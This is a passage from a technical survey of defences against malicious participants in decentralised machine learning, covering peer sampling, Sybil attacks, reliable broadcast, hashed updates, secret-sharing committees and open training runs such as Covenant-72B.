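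*BASALT* (2021) describes a protocol in which attackers gain less by repeating names. Each place in a peer's view has its own random ranking of names, and the peer keeps the best-ranked name it has heard for that place. Repeating a name does not change its rank. The protocol also favours exploring new peers when attackers flood the network with their identities.

These protocols were mainly meant to keep honest peers in contact. That is enough to spread a message but not for learning, because a peer with too many malicious neighbours in even one round may pass on the damage. Belal, Maouche and colleagues (2025) found in *GRANITE* that Basalt limits the malicious share of a view only on average. That share can rise sharply for a while whenever Basalt changes its rankings to get new neighbours.

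Their own protocol remembers every name a peer has ever received and ranks all of them when it chooses neighbours. Flooding helps attackers early on, but once a peer knows all the attackers' names, they have nothing more to add, while the number of honest names it knows, C(t), keeps growing. If there are B attackers, their expected share of a view is at most

$$\frac{B}{B+C(t)}$$

Suppose 30 of 300 peers are malicious, and a new peer knows 27 honest names when the attackers send it all 30 of theirs. Malicious names then make up 53% of those it knows, and this share falls towards 10% as the peer learns the other honest names. In simulations, the malicious share came close to the attackers' true share of the network after about 20 rounds.

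Belal and colleagues also adjust the robust rule to the estimated share of malicious participants. With 20 neighbours and a share of 10%, their formula allows for 12 attackers among them, although the average is two. That is very cautious, since allowing for seven would meet their target of at most one failure in a thousand draws.

In tests of the full GRANITE system, 300 peers had 20 neighbours each, and attackers both flooded the network with names and sent harmful models. With 10% malicious peers on MNIST, GRANITE reached an F1 score of 93%. Basalt reached 91% with the most cautious setting, which discounts all but one of the received models. With 30% malicious peers, GRANITE still trained successfully with at least one of its robust rules in every test. Basalt's models began to deteriorate by round 18, and after 40 rounds about 60% of honest peers were outside the largest group whose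 members could all reach one another.

The run with 30% malicious peers suggests that training doesn't need an honest majority in every draw. Even with perfectly random sampling, about three of the 210 honest peers would draw a malicious majority each round. The other honest peers apparently limited the damage. But Belal and colleagues tried only two ways of poisoning models and don't prove that training converges, so an attack that exploits these malicious majorities could still succeed.

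### Attackers who wait

Remembering the past can also help attackers, depending on what a peer remembers. A protocol named AUPE counts how often a peer has received each name and gives frequent names a lower chance of entering its view. Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Reveillere (2026), in *Hopper*, show how to get around this. The attackers behave normally until every name has a count of about c. They then start to flood the network, so that each of their names arrives γ times as often as an honest one. If an honest name arrives λ times per round, the ratio of the counts after Δ rounds of flooding is

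$$\frac{c+\gamma\lambda\Delta}{c+\lambda\Delta}$$

While c is much larger than the other terms, this ratio stays close to one and AUPE barely reacts. In a simulation with 1,000 peers, 20% of them malicious, the attackers waited 10,000 rounds, and their share of honest peers' views then jumped from 20% to about 68%.

Hopper fixes part of the problem by halving all its counts whenever its memory fills up, so that recent behaviour matters more. It recovered within a few hundred rounds, but only partly when attackers were numerous:

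| True malicious share | Share of honest peers' views after recovery |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 40% | 70% |

Small biases matter because robust rules fail when a draw contains unusually many malicious models. If a peer draws 30 models, raising the malicious share from 20% to 26% makes a malicious majority about 25 times more likely. At 47%, such majorities would be common, and at 70% no robust rule could help. Mukam and colleagues measured only the views and didn't train any models, so the effect on learning here is calculated rather than measured.

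GRANITE should be less vulnerable to attackers who wait, because it records which names a peer has seen but not how often. However, its list grows with the network, whereas Hopper's memory has a fixed size.

### Fake identities

Every result above treats b, the number of malicious identities, as fixed. In a Sybil attack, one participant creates many identities and so has many chances of being drawn. If ten of 100 peers are malicious and they add 80 fake identities, half of the identities in the network are malicious. More draws can't help, because they would come from this half-malicious population. GRANITE would make the problem worse in one respect, because its peers never delete a fake identity from their records.

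Belal and colleagues leave Sybil attacks out of scope, and Mukam and colleagues assume that something else prevents them. *RAPTEE* (2022) describes Brahms as designed for Sybil attacks as well as malicious peers, but according to Mukam and colleagues, Brahms relies on measures such as computational puzzles to make new identities harder to create. Basalt instead spreads its choice of peers over different ranges of internet addresses, so an attacker gains little from having many addresses in the same range.

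Federated learning is open to the same attack, because a server that accepts anyone as a client will accept fake clients too. The weakness comes from open membership rather than from the lack of a server. A server is a convenient place to check identities, but peers can check them without having a server combine their models. For example, twenty hospitals could have a registrar sign a list of members before training starts, then exchange models without the registrar's involvement. They would have to trust it to list the right members, but it would never see or alter a model.

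### When peers can't reach everyone

Devices that can contact only those nearby cannot draw neighbours at random from the whole network. Their links still change as they move, but which devices meet depends on chance and geography. Peers can share reports of who is connected to whom, but attackers can also falsify these. According to *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues, 2026), earlier work on changing mobile networks assumed that these reports were honest.

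In DMTT, peers sign their reports, and a new link counts only if several trusted witnesses confirm it. Each peer also keeps a trust score for every source. If peer i has just exchanged messages with peer j, it can check that j's list of neighbours includes i, which requires no knowledge of the wider network. Before a peer uses a neighbour's model, it also tests the model on its own data and rejects models more than five times as long as its own.

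Vaishnav and colleagues simulated 100 moving devices that learned to recognise human activities from sensor data. Between 10% and 80% of the devices were malicious, and these sent models full of random noise and reported only other attackers as their neighbours. DMTT gave these attackers no weight. The table shows the accuracy of honest peers on one of the two datasets, UCI HAR, where each peer trained a model suited to its own data.

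| Malicious share | DMTT | Training alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96.0% | 92% |
| 30% | 93.6% | 92% |
| 50% | 88.0% | 92% |
| 80% | 90.8% | 92.7% |

In Vaishnav and colleagues' own figures for UCI HAR, DMTT did worse than training alone when 40% or more of peers were malicious. This contradicts their description of it as the only method that did at least as well as training alone at every malicious share on both datasets. DMTT still held up far better than BALANCE, whose accuracy fell to 54% with 40% malicious peers and to 15% with 60%.

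The attack was easy to detect, both because the noise made the models useless and because every false report left out the peer that received it. An attacker could fix the omission by adding each recipient's name to the copy sent to that recipient. The recipients would then hold different versions of the same report, which they would discover only by comparing copies.

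## Can a protocol stop peers from telling different neighbours different things?

Honest peers can compare the updates they receive to catch a neighbour that sends conflicting versions. If they all end up with the same list of updates, each can apply the rule that an honest server would have used and get the same model. Decentralised learning then differs from federated learning mainly in the resources it needs.

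This idea is older than the claim that decentralised learning is always less robust. According to *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization* (2020), peers on a complete network can reproduce any algorithm designed for a server if fewer than a third of them are malicious. *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) repeats the result for synchronous systems, where every message arrives by a known deadline.

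### Four peers, one of them malicious

Suppose three honest peers, A, B and C, hold the values 0, 3 and 6, and a fourth peer, E, is malicious. All four are directly linked to each other. Each peer uses the trimmed mean, dropping the highest and lowest values. The table shows the values the honest peers end up with.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| E sends −100 to A, 3 to B and 100 to C | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
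| E does the same, but the peers compare what it sent | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E sends 100 to everyone | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| E sends 100 to a server | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

To compare, each peer tells the others what it received. A, B and C all learn that E sent −100, 3 and 100. No value has a majority, so they all discard E's update. E could also lie about what B sent, but A received 3 from B directly and C reports 3 too, so the majority value is still 3. The comparison raises the number of messages from 12 to 36, while using a server takes eight.

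In the third row, E sends everyone the same harmful value, so the peers find no mismatch when they compare copies. E still moves the result from 3 to 4.5, the same change it could make with a server.

With only three peers, the comparison fails. If E sends A one value and B reports receiving a different one from E, A can't tell whether E or B is lying. The one-third limit comes from this problem.

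### Signed updates

A digital signature shows who wrote a message because nobody else can forge it. If E signs −100 for A and 100 for B, the two copies together prove that E cheated, so three peers are enough. *Predictions Can Only Help! Communication Efficient Byzantine Agreement with Predictions* (2026) includes an agreement algorithm with signatures that tolerates any malicious share below one half, which is also the limit with an honest server.

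E could show its second version to A just before the deadline, leaving A no time to warn B. The classic remedy is to accept a late copy only if every peer that passed it on has signed it, and to allow one more relay step than there are attackers. Any copy that arrives at the last step must then have passed through an honest peer, who would have sent it to everyone. With 33 attackers, this takes 34 steps.

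Signatures also help on sparse networks. A malicious peer can refuse to pass on a signed update but can't alter it, so honest updates reach every honest peer as long as the honest peers remain connected to one another. On the dumbbell network, the single honest link between the two groups is enough to carry updates between them.

The two impossibility proofs for sparse networks also no longer apply. In Gaucher and colleagues' proof, the attackers tell two linked groups different things, which signed copies would expose. The attacker in He and colleagues' proof invents a group of peers, which an agreed list of members would rule out. With signatures, deadlines and such a list, a low μ₂ slows agreement but doesn't reduce the number of attackers that peers can tolerate. The drawback is that every update must reach every peer.

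### When messages can be late

Reliable broadcast prevents conflicting updates even over the internet, where messages can take any amount of time, provided they eventually arrive. Each peer repeats the version it received to everyone, and accepts a version only after more than (n + f)/2 peers have repeated it, where n is the number of peers and f is the number of attackers. With ten peers and three attackers, that means seven. Any two groups of seven share at least four peers. At least one of those four is honest, and an honest peer repeats only one version, so two honest peers can't accept different versions. A further round of confirmations ensures that if one honest peer accepts an update, all honest peers eventually do.

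But peers can't tell a silent attacker from a slow honest peer, so they must continue after hearing from n − f participants. Two peers' lists may therefore contain different updates, but not different versions of the same update.

In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020) show that learning doesn't require identical lists. It requires only what they call averaging agreement. Let Δ(x) be the largest distance between any two honest peers' starting vectors. For any chosen N, the peers must finish with vectors y such that

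$$\Delta(y) \le \frac{\Delta(x)}{2^N}, \qquad \|\bar{y}-\bar{x}\| \le C\,\Delta(x)$$

where x̄ and ȳ are the honest averages before and after. The first condition brings peers as close together as they like, and the second limits how far attackers can move their average.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that averaging agreement and robust learning are equivalent. To learn, peers run averaging agreement on their gradients, take a training step, and run it again on their models. The final gradient then has length at most about CK, where K is the largest difference between two honest peers' gradients at the same parameters. Conversely, suppose each peer j trains with the loss ‖θ − x_j‖². The average loss is lowest at the average of the x_j, so any robust learning algorithm also solves averaging agreement with nearly the same C.

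Because the two problems are equivalent, limits on one imply limits on the other. With h honest peers and f malicious ones, C must be at least f/h if messages arrive on time, or 2f/h if they may be late. If ten of 100 peers are malicious, those minimums are 0.11 and 0.22.

Late messages also lower the breakdown point to one third, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues say their limits for late messages apply to a trusted server too. If four of ten clients are malicious, a server that can't wait for everyone must proceed with six updates, four of which could be malicious. With deadlines, they say, peers using reliable broadcast and the trimmed mean need only an honest majority. This requires signatures, because three peers exchanging unsigned messages can't identify the liar even when everything arrives on time. On a complete network, the breakdown point is therefore one half with deadlines and one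 third without them, whether or not there is a server.

For the size of the error, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove a C of 4f/√h with reliable broadcast and the trimmed mean. This is 4.2 in the example above, or 19 times the minimum. Their other method, which averages the most tightly grouped updates, comes within a factor of about 1.5 of the minimum when attackers are rare, but it requires that fewer than one sixth of peers be malicious.

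The speed tests used ten machines and allowed for one attacker. Compared with plain averaging among all ten, the grouping method was at most 1.7 times slower when data were similar, and nearly three times that when data differed. Reliable broadcast slowed training by slightly more than a factor of ten. The tests did not measure how well the protection worked.

Newer broadcast protocols send less data. In *Amortized Asynchronous Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Optimal Resilience* (2026), the sender gives a long message to a small committee, which checks that its members have the same version and helps to distribute it. Averaged over many messages, the data sent per message is then proportional to the number of peers, n, times the message's length. If all n peers broadcast an update, the total is of the same order as for an unchecked exchange on a complete network, so most of the traffic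 comes from sending every update to everyone.

### Comparing hashes instead of updates

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and in practice nobody can find two files with the same one. Peers can therefore compare hashes instead of whole updates. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, combine this with a way of sharing out the server's work, so that no peer has to receive every update in full:

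1. Each peer computes a gradient, splits it into n parts, and broadcasts a signed hash of each part. Peers ban anyone who broadcasts contradictory hashes.
2. Peer j receives part j from everyone, checks it against the hashes, and combines the parts with a clipping rule.
3. Peer j broadcasts a hash of the combined part, then sends the part itself to everyone.
4. The peers draw random numbers together and use them to check the combined parts.
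5. Randomly chosen validators recompute other peers' gradients. If a validator reports a mismatch, everyone repeats the calculation and bans whoever lied.

The fourth step uses the fact that, under the clipping rule, the clipped differences between the inputs and the correct result add up to zero. Suppose the inputs are 0, 3 and 6 and nothing needs clipping. The correct result is 3, and the differences are −3, 0 and 3. If the peer that combines the parts reports 4 instead, the differences are −4, −1 and 2, which add up to −3. For long vectors, each peer publishes a single number, its difference measured along a random direction. The combining peer can't prepare for this check because it committed to its result before anyone knew the direction.

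With 100 peers, this takes the equivalent of 198 full updates per round, compared with 200 for a server. Each peer also handles hashes and other short values, whose number grows with the square of the number of peers, but these are small compared with a large model.

Gorbunov and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 peers, seven of which began attacking after 1,000 steps. The peers usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With strong clipping and one validator per step, training recovered from every attack except ALIE, which keeps malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones. Recovering from ALIE required two validators per step, which used an eighth of the computing power. Three defences at a trusted server, clipping and two kinds of median, failed against most of the attacks.

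The peers did better here because they could check one another's work and ban attackers. This shows that a good protocol among peers can outperform a weaker one at an honest server. A server could do the same checking and banning, so the result doesn't favour decentralised learning itself.

The method is severely restricted because every peer must have access to all the training data. Validators couldn't otherwise recompute anyone's gradient. It suits volunteers training a language model on public text, but not hospitals with private records.

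### Voting on who sent what

*Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) describes a protocol in which peers keep their data private and pass models only to neighbours. Every transfer produces a signed record with a hash of the model. Some participants, called full nodes, collect these records and reconstruct which model went where. They can then use the records that had reached each participant to work out how that participant would have voted on a model, so nobody needs to send votes. The full nodes exchange their conclusions and certify a list of models. If a peer signs two different models for the same round, the full nodes exclude both.

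The guarantees hold only if fewer than a third of all participants, and fewer than a third of full nodes, are malicious. Messages may be late but must eventually arrive. Peers agree on which models are acceptable, but each averages only the certified models it has received, so their results can differ.

Before a round can end, most peers must hold at least two thirds of all the models. With 100 peers and the settings used in the tests, this takes at least 66 exchanges and up to 6,900 model transfers, compared with 9,900 on a complete network. Passing models only to neighbours may therefore save as little as about 30% of the transfers.

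In a test with 50 peers, about 15% of them malicious, the protocol reached 98.4% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 95.4% for a method without any defence. The attackers sent oversized, misdirected, backdoored or outdated models, but none sent conflicting versions to different neighbours. The gain therefore came from the filters that inspect models, and the experiments did not test the defence against inconsistent updates.

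### Committees that compute on hidden data

Broadcasting updates reveals them to every participant. *Giskard* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing unless enough of them are combined. Small random committees compute on the pieces without seeing the numbers.

Sorting hidden numbers takes a lot of computation, so in Giskard the peers find the median by answering yes-or-no questions. If A to D hold 0, 3, 6 and 9 and E is malicious, the first question might be "Is your value at most 4?" Each peer sends its hidden answer to a committee, which checks that it is a valid yes or no. A tree of committees adds up the answers, and the top committee publishes the total with random noise added for privacy. A and B answer yes, so E decides whether yes has a majority and whether the search continues below or above 4. E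 has no influence at 2, where only A says yes, or at 8, where three honest peers do. Apart from the noise, E can place the result only between 3 and 6, the same range as with a trimmed mean at a server. E can't give peers different results, because they all receive the same totals.

Giskard requires deadlines and works only if fewer than a quarter of participants are malicious. It also assumes that attackers choose whom to corrupt before the protocol draws the committees, which then stay the same throughout training.

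Touat and colleagues' figures for up to a million participants are modelled from their code, not measured in a run of that size. With 10% of participants malicious, the busiest participant would send and receive 1.99 terabytes to find the median of a single parameter, which would take over four hours at one gigabit per second. Both the data and the time grow in proportion to the number of parameters, so even a model with 1,000 parameters would need about half a year per round. An earlier design with one committee would need far more communication, but Giskard is still a long way from practical for neural networks.

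The next table compares the methods for 100 participants. It counts only full-size updates and leaves out hashes, signatures and votes.

| Method | Malicious share tolerated | Needs deadlines? | Updates sent per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest server | Under 1/2 | Yes | 200 |
| Relaying unsigned updates in full | Under 1/3 | Yes | At least 980,100 |
| Signed updates, relaying only hashes | Under 1/2 | Yes | About 9,900 |
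| Reliable broadcast, newer version | Under 1/3 | No | A small multiple of 9,900 |
| Gorbunov and colleagues (public data) | Under 1/2 | Yes | 198 |
| Taherpour and Wang | Under 1/3 | No | Up to 6,900 |
| Giskard | Under 1/4 | Yes | Hidden answers only, at a much higher cost |

### What a shared list doesn't prevent

Attackers can still stay silent. In protocols with deadlines, an honest peer with a slow connection looks like an attacker and may lose its place. Gorbunov and colleagues let any peer remove another that breaks the rules, but the accuser must leave too. Each removal takes out at least one attacker and at most one honest peer, so a malicious minority can't use it to gain a majority. Without deadlines, silence can stall training. Taherpour and Wang capped each round at 13 exchanges among 15 peers. With 20% of peers malicious, 12% to 25% of rounds reached the cap, compared with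 4% to 9% when everyone was honest.

An attacker can also wait to see the honest updates before choosing its own, which a client in federated learning can't do. Peers can prevent this by broadcasting hashes of their updates first and revealing the updates afterwards, as in Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol. Several attackers could still commit to different updates and reveal only the most useful one, but peers can set a deadline and ban any that don't reveal theirs by then. When the training data are public, hashes don't hide much, since an attacker can compute the honest gradients itself.

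Attackers who send the same harmful update to every neighbour remain the largest problem. Touat and colleagues tested three rules with 100 participants, 25 of them malicious, and no encryption. The attackers sent a reversed version of the average honest update. The table shows each rule's best accuracy on MNIST during training.

| Participants' data | Giskard's median | Trimmed mean | CAF |
|---|---|---|---|
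| Very uneven | 18% | 47% | 97% |
| Moderately uneven | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| Similar | 97% | 97% | 99% |

CAF, a filter based on how updates vary together, did far better on very uneven data. But it takes too much computation to run on hidden updates, so for now peers can use it only if they broadcast their updates openly.

### Is a committee a server in another form?

Whoever controls a committee can harm everyone at once, as with a server, but no particular participant has to be honest. How much that helps depends on the committee's size. If 10% of a large population is malicious, a random committee of 20 has about a 4% chance of being at least a quarter malicious, which is too many for Giskard. For a committee of 100, the chance is about 1 in 77,000. Touat and colleagues aim for less than one in a trillion, which requires larger committees and explains part of the overhead.

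Electing a single peer to combine the updates is much riskier. If 10% of peers are malicious, one of them would be elected once every ten rounds on average and could send everyone any model it liked. Gorbunov and colleagues also have individual peers combine the updates, each for one part of the model, but the other peers can check the result. Since nobody has to trust these peers, they don't count as servers for the purposes of robustness.

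In Taherpour and Wang's standard test, six of the 15 participants were full nodes and two participants were malicious. Five of the six full nodes must sign to end a round, so two malicious full nodes could block training by refusing to sign. If the six full nodes were chosen at random, both malicious participants would be among them one time in seven.

### What open training runs have used

The largest open run so far didn't use any of these protocols. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how volunteers trained a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet without needing approval to join. Participants uploaded compressed updates to cloud storage. A validator tested some of the updates on small batches of data, scored the participants and chose whose updates to include. Everyone then downloaded the chosen updates and scaled them relative to their median size,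 so that no single update could dominate.

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier live run with a 1.2-billion-parameter model that used the scoring system, Gauntlet. To catch participants who copy others' work, Gauntlet also compares how much an update improves the model on the participant's assigned data and on other data.

Shared storage prevents inconsistent updates with little overhead, as long as it gives everyone the same file. But the validator decides which updates count, and the storage company carries all the traffic, so together they do much of a server's work. A blockchain coordinates the participants, but it doesn't check the updates. On several benchmarks, the finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre. Open participation therefore didn't ruin the run, though the result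 doesn't show how the system would have coped with a determined attacker.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) found that most designs also relied on central coordination, either synchronising the model through one server or having an organisation manage the machines, and that no training protocol was yet fully decentralised. *Agora* (2026) comes closer to direct exchange between participants. They average a small fraction of their parameters in the background so that nobody has to wait for a slow connection. Requiring them to agree on a complete list of updates before every step would make them wait again.
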